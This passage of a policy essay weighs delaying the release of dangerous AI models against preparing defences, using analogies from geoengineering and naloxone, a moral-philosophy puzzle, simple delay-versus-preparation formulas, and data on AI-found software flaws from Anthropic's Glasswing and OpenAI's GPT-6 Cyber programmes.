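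Surveys don't test whether people put less effort into prevention because they expect others to use the fallback. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, had 120 students play a game for money. In each round, groups of three faced a loss, and each player could spend up to 100 units on reducing it. From the sixth round, about half the players could also use a free but imperfect form of geoengineering afterwards. These players spent an average of 41 units on prevention, compared with 33 for the players without a fallback.

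The likely reason for this result limits how far it applies to AI. Players may have spent more on prevention to protect themselves from each other's use of geoengineering. Whichever player wanted the most geoengineering set the level for the whole group, and the groups ended up with about 25% more than was best for them. Nobody has a similar reason to fear DNA screening or offline backups, so these defences probably won't frighten people into supporting release tests.

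*Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022) describes a game in which one player, the "policymaker", decided whether to use geoengineering and the others, the "citizens", paid for prevention. The citizens kept paying even when they had geoengineering as a fallback. But policymakers expected them to stop, so they withheld a fallback that would have left everyone better off. An official who delays stockpiling masks for fear of making the public complacent about AI could make the same mistake.

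The climate experiments are good evidence that a short, balanced description of a fallback doesn't much reduce public support for prevention. They are weaker evidence of what years of political messaging would do, and almost no evidence of how the small number of people who decide whether to publish a model would react.

### Developers and budgets

A few companies make those decisions, so their reactions matter more than public opinion. In his essay *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, the climate economist Gernot Wagner warns that vested interests will "surely exploit" geoengineering as another reason to do too little about emissions. An AI company with a commercial reason to publish could likewise justify publishing by pointing to better defences, or by saying it expects someone else to publish anyway.

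A simple calculation shows how that expectation could fulfil itself. Suppose a developer has five competitors and thinks each has a 20% chance of publishing an equally dangerous model this year. The chance that none of them does is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%,

so there is a one-in-three chance that the developer's own restraint will keep the capability private for the year. If an official forecast then persuades it that each competitor's chance is 40%, this falls to 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The developer may decide that holding back is pointless. If all six companies reason in this way, all six publish, and the forecast comes true.

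A regulator could point out that this reasoning accounts for whether somebody will publish during the year, but not when. If the next release is five months away, a developer that waits still gives defenders five months. Z.ai did wait with GLM-5.3, though only for two weeks.

Companies do defend their own models by pointing to what others have already released. They can do so under the widely used test of marginal risk, which considers only the risk a model adds to what is already available. Anthropic made this kind of argument in June when it objected to the order restricting its models. But these arguments rely on the availability of other models, and nobody has shown that a developer published a dangerous model because governments had improved their defences. Developers who expect to be sued might become bolder if better defences made a disaster less likely. Others would probably publish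 for the same commercial reasons whether or not defences improved.

Money is easier to trace in principle. A Grist article about an argument with Roger Pielke agreed with him that the UN climate convention treats money spent on adaptation as money taken from cutting emissions, and called this a poor framing. Grist also thought both sides accepted that funds were limited. Adaptation's share of climate finance can rise while both budgets grow, so it can't show whether one kind of spending has displaced the other. That would require knowing what governments would otherwise have spent.

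The same problem would arise with AI, and much of the spending serves both prevention and preparation for its failure. When AISI measures how well a new model can hack, the result can support a decision to delay the model's release, and power companies can use it to decide what to prepare for. Other defences, such as hospital ventilation or replacing old industrial equipment, are funded from budgets that would never have paid for chip inspectors. Prevention and preparation are more likely to compete for scarce specialists and ministers' attention than for money.

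### The dispute over naloxone

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose, usually within minutes. Between 2001 and 2017, every American state passed a law that made it easier for drug users, their friends or families to get it. Some people objected that users would take more risks if they expected someone to revive them.

The economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee tested this in a 2018 working paper by comparing states that passed such laws at different times. They found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts after the laws passed, and no overall fall in opioid deaths. In the Midwest, deaths rose by 14%. They suggested that people saved by naloxone may go on using drugs, or that easier access may encourage riskier use. Only the second explanation would support the objection, because naloxone is meant to keep drug users alive.

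Other researchers doubted that the laws had caused the increases. States often passed them because overdoses were already rising, and fentanyl, a far stronger opioid, was reaching different regions at different times. The date of a law is also a poor measure of how many people carried naloxone. Emergency visits may rise because people who would have died at home reach a hospital alive. Daniel Rees and colleagues studied deaths from 1999 to 2014 and found that the laws were associated with 9% to 11% fewer opioid deaths. They found no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers.

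Alexander Walley and colleagues measured actual naloxone distribution in 19 Massachusetts communities. Overdose death rates were 27% lower where programmes had trained up to 100 people per 100,000 residents than where there were no programmes, and 46% lower where they had trained more. The communities weren't chosen at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Still, the evidence on balance favours naloxone, and in 2023 American regulators allowed shops to sell it as a nasal spray without a prescription.

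Even if some users do take more risks, deaths can still fall. If naloxone makes each overdose 30% less likely to kill, overdoses would have to rise by 43% before total deaths went up, because 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43. The same sum applies to AI. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of becoming public this year, and preparation would reduce the damage by 40%. The chance would have to rise to 50% before preparing did more harm than good:

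0.30 / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50.

If preparation reduced the damage by only 10%, a rise in the chance of prevention failing from 30% to about 33% would cancel the benefit. The objection is therefore strongest for dangers that defences do little to reduce, such as a fast-spreading pathogen, and much weaker for ordinary hacking.

The comparison with naloxone is limited because drug users risk their own lives, while a developer that publishes a hacking model mostly puts other people at risk. Naloxone makes an overdose less deadly, which changes what users stand to lose. Better defences against hacking do little to protect the developer, unless courts would otherwise have made it pay for the damage. But they give it a respectable excuse for publishing, and surveys of drug users can't show how often companies would use that excuse.

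### False security

Insisting on a control that nobody can enforce may delay preparation. A hospital manager who believes the government has kept hacking models out of criminals' hands has less reason to replace old equipment this year.

Suppose defences cost 10, and a dangerous release would cause damage of 100 without them and 40 with them. The defences are worth buying if the chance of a release is above 17%, since they save 60 whenever one occurs. A government that trusts its ban and puts the chance at 5% won't buy them. If the true chance is 50%, its expected loss is 50. With the defences it would have been

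10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30.

The misplaced trust costs 20, even if the ban itself does no harm.

Pielke and colleagues thought something similar had happened in climate policy, where the focus on emissions had distracted governments from larger causes of harm. Policymakers in the Philippines had begun to worry about the sea rising by one to three millimetres a year, but paid little attention to groundwater pumping, which was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more. Scientists had known for decades that a disaster like Hurricane Katrina would strike New Orleans, yet afterwards people argued about whether global warming had contributed. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries' payments for adaptation were voluntary and covered only the additional harm from climate change.

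A government could make the same error by preparing only for attacks that AI makes possible. The attackers in late 2026 mostly exploited old weaknesses, and fixing these will make an organisation safer whether or not a ban on dangerous models works.

Voluntary promises can also give people too much confidence. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published its most advanced models in 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. They add that outsiders cannot verify whether companies follow such frameworks or whether the frameworks work. One company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. An official who counts companies with safety policies could therefore overestimate how well the public is protected.

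There is little evidence on how often controls on AI have made anyone slower to prepare, so this danger is no better established than the risk that preparation will weaken prevention. But it is easier to guard against, because a government can publish tests of how well a control is working. AISI did this when it measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones. People who know that the lag is only a few months are less likely to mistake a delay for permanent protection.

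### Professor Procrastinate

Suppose a government is confident that a foreign company will publish dangerous model weights, although the company ought not to. Should the government plan around what the company will do or what it ought to do? Philosophers have discussed a related puzzle since 1986, when Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described the hypothetical case of Professor Procrastinate in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*.

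An editor asks the professor to review a new book. He is the best person for the job and could write the review if he accepted, but he would keep putting it off and never finish. If he declines, the editor will find someone less expert who will finish. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, and the worst is that he accepts and doesn't.

Jackson and Pargetter think he ought to decline. Their view, actualism, compares what would actually happen if he accepted with what would happen if he declined. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him and only his own character stops him from completing it.

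Each answer has an awkward consequence. Under possibilism, the professor ought to accept, even though the editor will then predictably get no review. Under actualism, he seems to escape a duty by being lazy. Jackson and Pargetter reply that he still ought to accept and write the review, and that he deserves criticism for not doing so. They grant the odd result that he ought to do both but ought not to accept.

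The puzzle is less troubling when the expected failure is someone else's. The American government can't choose for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's restraint isn't part of any course of action the government could take. Even a possibilist can therefore advise the government to stockpile masks. The government should still ask whether a treaty, a sanction or an offer could change DeepSeek's decision, because its forecast of what DeepSeek will do should depend on what the government itself does.

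A government faces the professor's problem when it has to predict its own conduct. Suppose a minister is considering a ban on publishing certain models. The best outcome is to pass the ban and enforce it, but she expects her successors to grant exemptions whenever a large company complains. If passing the ban would also lead hospitals to stop preparing, an unenforced ban would be the worst outcome. An actualist would tell her to work on defences instead, and a possibilist would tell her to pass the ban because the government could enforce it if it chose to.

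A numerical example shows when the disagreement matters. Suppose an enforced ban is worth 10, defences alone are worth 6 and an unenforced ban is worth nothing. If the chance of enforcement is q, the ban has an expected value of 10q, so an actualist who judges by expected value would choose it when q is above 60%. The minister may be able to raise q by hiring the inspectors before the law takes effect, or by writing penalties that apply automatically unless parliament votes to remove them. The philosopher Douglas Portmore has proposed a middle position, in which people should choose among the courses of action that their present intentions can secure. On his view, the minister should ask what she can settle now, while she has the will to do it.

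Unlike the professor, who must either accept or decline, she can pass the ban and also pay for defences in case it fails.

A developer can misuse actualism more easily. Its managers might say that competition will force them to publish within a year anyway, so they may as well publish today. That treats their own future decision as beyond their control, but they can still change it, for example by giving an outside body a veto over the release.

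### When a forecast lowers the standard

A government can expect a dangerous release and still forbid it. For example, it can assume in its health planning that somebody will publish a dangerous biological AI model, while penalising any company within its jurisdiction that does.

The separation no longer holds when a rule depends on the forecast. If a regulator considers only how much danger a release would add to what other companies will probably publish, each pessimistic forecast becomes a reason to approve more releases. The regulator can avoid this by judging models against a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help with a pathogen. Some companies would then have to hold back models comparable to those their foreign rivals publish, which is a real drawback, but the rule would no longer weaken whenever the forecast got worse.

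Forecasts can also affect what people consider normal. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested signs at Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were stealing fossilised wood. The researchers left marked pieces along the paths and counted how many disappeared. When a sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, visitors stole about 8% of the pieces. When a sign asked them not to take any, they stole less than 2%. Telling visitors that theft was common apparently made it seem more acceptable.

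Companies with lawyers and investors may respond differently from tourists, but they watch one another closely. A habit of publishing might also be hard to reverse. One reader of Toner's essay worried that a society that had accepted proliferation might be unable to change course later.

The results from the park suggest that the wording of a forecast matters. An official who says that dangerous models will "inevitably" become public tells developers that companies normally publish such models. She could instead give the same estimate, say that publication would be wrong, and name companies that have held models back, as Alibaba did with its newest Qwen model.

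## How should effort be divided between delay and adaptation?

A government that wants both delay and preparation has to decide whether to spend its next million on chip inspectors or on engineers who fix hospital software. The better choice depends on how long a capability stays closed, how fast defences improve in that time, and whether the danger is one catastrophe or a long series of smaller attacks. The formulas below are simple illustrations made for this text, and their numbers are invented unless a source is named.

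### A single catastrophe

Let T be the lag between closed and open-weight models, in months. Suppose that defenders start work at once and that their work reduces the harm from an attack at a steady monthly rate, k. If someone attacks soon after the open release, the expected loss is proportional to

e^(−kT),

where 1 is the loss with no preparation. With a lag of six months, which is within the range AISI measured for hacking, and a k of 0.05, or about 5% a month, the loss is 0.74.

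Doubling the lag to 12 months reduces the loss to 0.55, and so does doubling the speed of preparation. Doubling both reduces it to 0.30. The separate reductions add up to 0.38, but the combined reduction is 0.44. Delay and faster preparation reinforce each other because defenders get more done in each extra month.

For small changes, this holds as long as kT is below 1, because an extra month reduces the loss by about k × e^(−kT), which grows with k until kT reaches 1. By then preparation has already removed 63% of the loss, leaving less for further improvements to remove.

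If k is zero, delay postpones the catastrophe, which is worth something to the people who live through the extra months, but doesn't make it any smaller. Delay is therefore a poor answer to a danger when nobody is preparing for it or when preparation doesn't work.

The loss depends only on k multiplied by T, so lengthening the lag by 1% helps as much as speeding up preparation by 1%. The government should spend its next million on whichever 1% improvement costs less.

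### Harm that continues after release

Most hacking is a continuing problem. Suppose attacks begin when the capability becomes open and never stop, while preparation keeps reducing the harm they do each month. The total harm from month T onwards is then proportional to

e^(−kT) / k,

measured in months of harm at the unprepared level.

| Lag (T) | Monthly rate of preparation (k) | Loss from a single catastrophe | Total continuing harm |
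|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.05 | 0.74 | 14.8 |
| 12 months | 0.05 | 0.55 | 11.0 |
| 6 months | 0.10 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| 12 months | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.0 |

Doubling the lag prevents 3.8 months of harm, and doubling the speed of preparation prevents 9.3. Doing both prevents 11.8 months, less than the sum of about 13, so here the two partly substitute for each other. An extra month of delay avoids a month of attacks, which would do less damage if defences were better. Delay still helps when k is zero, because each extra month avoids a month of attacks at full strength.

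At the starting values, speeding up preparation by 1% reduces continuing harm more than four times as much as lengthening the lag by 1%. For everyday criminal hacking, most of the effort should therefore go into preparation, unless delay takes much less effort to achieve. The first formula, in which preparation and delay matter equally, is a closer fit for an attack that shuts down a power grid or starts a pandemic.

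### How much a leaky control is worth

Suppose a rule would extend the lag by d months, but only works with probability s. If it fails, the capability becomes open after T months anyway. Against a single catastrophe, the rule is worth having if it costs less than

s × D × (e^(−kT) − e^(−k(T + d))),

where D is the expected loss without preparation. Take a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of happening, so that D is $10 billion. A rule that would extend the lag from six months to 12, but has only a 30% chance of working, is then worth up to about $580 million. If preparation were twice as fast, the same rule would be worth about $740 million, and if nobody were preparing it would be worth nothing.

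A rule with a 70% chance of failing can therefore be worth the effort, as long as people don't rely on it. If hospitals and power companies trusted the rule and let their preparation slow from 5% a month to just under 4%, the whole benefit would disappear.

### What the formulas leave out

The cost of a rule includes what harmless users lose when they can't have the model, which is hard to put in dollars. Restrictions can also keep a capability from defenders. If a rule doubles the lag but halves the speed of preparation, kT and the loss from a single catastrophe stay the same, but continuing harm doubles from 14.8 to 29.6. This is a realistic worry. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports complaints from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defenders, leave them at a disadvantage against attackers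 who use open-weight models without safeguards.

Delay also gives power to whoever decides when it ends. In *Locked Down*, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects the US government to gain control over advanced AI in small steps, each a response to a real risk. Companies already ask officials before releasing a model, he writes, and intelligence agencies will then argue that only they have the secret information needed to judge it. Leicht would tolerate considerably more misuse if more of the world could use the best models. But he considers tighter control inevitable, so he recommends sharing it among civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators. The formulas include neither this shift in power nor the value of wider access, and a government that counted only expected attacks would choose too much delay.

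The same engineers may also have to prepare against more than one new capability at once. If preparation against each of two capabilities went half as fast, the loss from each after six months would be 0.86 instead of 0.74.

The formulas also assume that defences improve smoothly. A stockpile of masks fits this assumption because it protects some people even when it is half full. But a vaccine protects almost nobody while it is still being tested, so a delay that ends shortly before the vaccine is ready adds little protection.

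A model could become dangerous after it is published, with no new release for a regulator to stop. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe "non-model gains", which users can get without a better underlying model by letting a model work for longer, connecting it to tools or having several copies work together. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

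### Tiered release

Several proposals combine delay and preparation. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose that evaluators consider whether a model at a given capability level is safe to publish under current conditions and, if it isn't, what would make it safe. More capable models would face stricter conditions, and developers might eventually offer some weights only to verified users for approved purposes.

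Under such a rule, the length of a delay can depend on the state of the defences. If a regulator required preparation to halve the expected loss before publication, the wait would be

ln(2) / k

months, which is 14 months if k is 0.05 and seven if it is 0.10. A developer that wanted to publish sooner would have a reason to help hospitals and software makers prepare. However, a regulator would need a reliable measure of how well prepared a country is, which Gandhi and colleagues lacked when they assessed Australia.

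The wait also achieves little if other developers don't wait too. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety tests, which included training it to carry out malicious tasks. OpenAI published the model after concluding that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without reporting comparable tests.

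### Early access and early warning

Giving defenders access to a model before everyone else makes better use of a delay without lengthening it. Developers can do this more safely through their own service than by handing out the weights. Bernardi and colleagues cite Meta's first Llama model, which someone leaked online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request.

Defenders can also start sooner if they hear about new capabilities sooner. Özcan and colleagues want the agencies responsible for areas such as power grids and chemical weapons to work with AI safety institutes. The agencies would explain which abilities would be dangerous in their field, and the institutes would warn them when a model was close to having one. A government could also decide in advance what each warning would trigger. For example, if a closed model passed a certain biology test, the health ministry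 would immediately order masks with money parliament had already approved. A false alarm would cost relatively little, because the masks would also be useful in a natural pandemic.

Adaptation has to start earlier for some dangers than for others. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) think the makers of important software may have needed only a few weeks' notice to deal with Mythos Preview, but that governments have to start on biological defences well before a dangerous model exists. They also want CAISI to develop tests for open-weight models now, on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards. They expect that without such tests, officials will either ban too much after the next shock or have no choice but to live with the model.

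Goemans and colleagues propose measures ranging from supervising cloud computing companies to helping society recover from attacks. They raise the objection that a government will do these things badly if it tries them all, and reply that governments would be unprepared if they waited until controls on models had clearly failed. That is a reason to plan early, but it doesn't show which measures to pay for first. The k/T comparison can help with that, at least roughly. At the starting values, an extra month of delay protects against a catastrophe as much as raising k from 0.05 to about 0.058, so an official can ask which costs less.

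### What companies and governments have paid for

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to give defenders early access. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic began in April with 12 large technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *AI Found 10,000 Critical Bugs. Most Still Aren't Fixed* (2026) puts Anthropic's contribution at $100 million in credits for using its own models, not cash for repairs.

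In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme and created three levels of access. Incident responders and people who maintain open-source software can apply for the first. The second is for organisations that test networks by attacking them with permission. The third has the fewest restrictions and covers systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic and the US government vet the third level's members together, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

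Government decisions and the supply of computing power, as well as a developer's willingness, limit how many defenders can have such access. Leicht reports that the administration at one point stopped Anthropic from expanding Glasswing, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that officials cited a shortage of computing power as one important reason.

OpenAI has similar programmes. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of approved customers. Its researchers had already used the model to find 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser and to build exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI also sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The Vanguard USA reports that the search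 cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 for each of the 948 flaws, and that OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative for security staff who protect infrastructure such as electricity and water.

Governments have also acted. America's 2025 AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders properly. AISI has started a societal resilience programme that studies how people use AI and what could go wrong, such as autonomous agents destabilising financial markets.

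### Have defenders used the time?

Anthropic's figures from Project Glasswing, which finds flaws in open-source software, offer some evidence. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them, or 6%, according to a copy of the figures posted on Openwall (2026), a security site. By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard showed 5,087 reports and 629 fixes, or 12%. Maintainers were fixing about 100 flaws a month, but the number of unfixed reports had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

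These figures allow a very rough estimate of k. If maintainers had received all 5,087 reports when Glasswing began, fixing 12% in seven months would mean a k of about 0.02. A six-month lag would then reduce the loss from a catastrophe by only 11%, instead of 26% with the invented value of 0.05. Many reports were much newer than seven months, so the maintainers worked faster than this estimate implies. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the project's own code is fixed, and users may not install the fix for months.

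Most of the 37,966 possible flaws never reached a maintainer. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of the reviewed flaws as real. Anthropic had already written in its first progress report that the bottleneck was people's capacity to check, report and repair flaws. In June, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, calculated that clearing the backlog would take about 2.4 years at the pace of the first two months.

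VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity was harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He used Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, where only 217 were marked as fixed. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total, while the ledger gained just 15 fixes. But the ledger probably understates progress, because Anthropic updates it in infrequent batches and the dashboard shows 629 fixes, almost three times as many.

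Some reports also waste maintainers' time. In October Anthropic introduced a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he had examined 34 by early November. Nineteen of those weren't security flaws, and six were real but minor. An unpaid maintainer who spends an evening on a false report has less time for real ones, so giving defenders a better tool for finding flaws can slow their repairs.

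Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws he could trace to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be low because software owners patched most of the flaws before attackers could use them, and one can't tell from his count which explanation is right.

Companies seem to do better with their own software. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, Amodei writes that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A company can order its engineers to fix a flaw and install the patch on its machines the same day, whereas a volunteer has to find the time and then wait for other people to update. CNA reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but that figure comes from a survey of partners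 and doesn't show how many they fixed. Outsiders can check little of this. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained about an earlier progress report, saying that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details.

The claim that a few weeks are enough for software is plausible for a large company with its own engineers but too optimistic for much open-source code. Spending on early access would probably achieve more if more of it paid for people to check reports, write patches and install them.

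Defenders will soon have less time to fix each software flaw. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, whether or not a fix is ready. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) explains that the company no longer expects flaws to stay private for months, because other AI models increasingly find the same ones. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for unknown flaws, will cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

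With a third of the time, maintainers would have to work three times as fast to be as well prepared when the details come out. Some may work faster because of the deadline, and Anthropic promises to include a patch with its reports where it can. For critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, it will agree a separate timetable with the supplier. This will give the owners of those systems more time, unless someone else finds the same flaw first.
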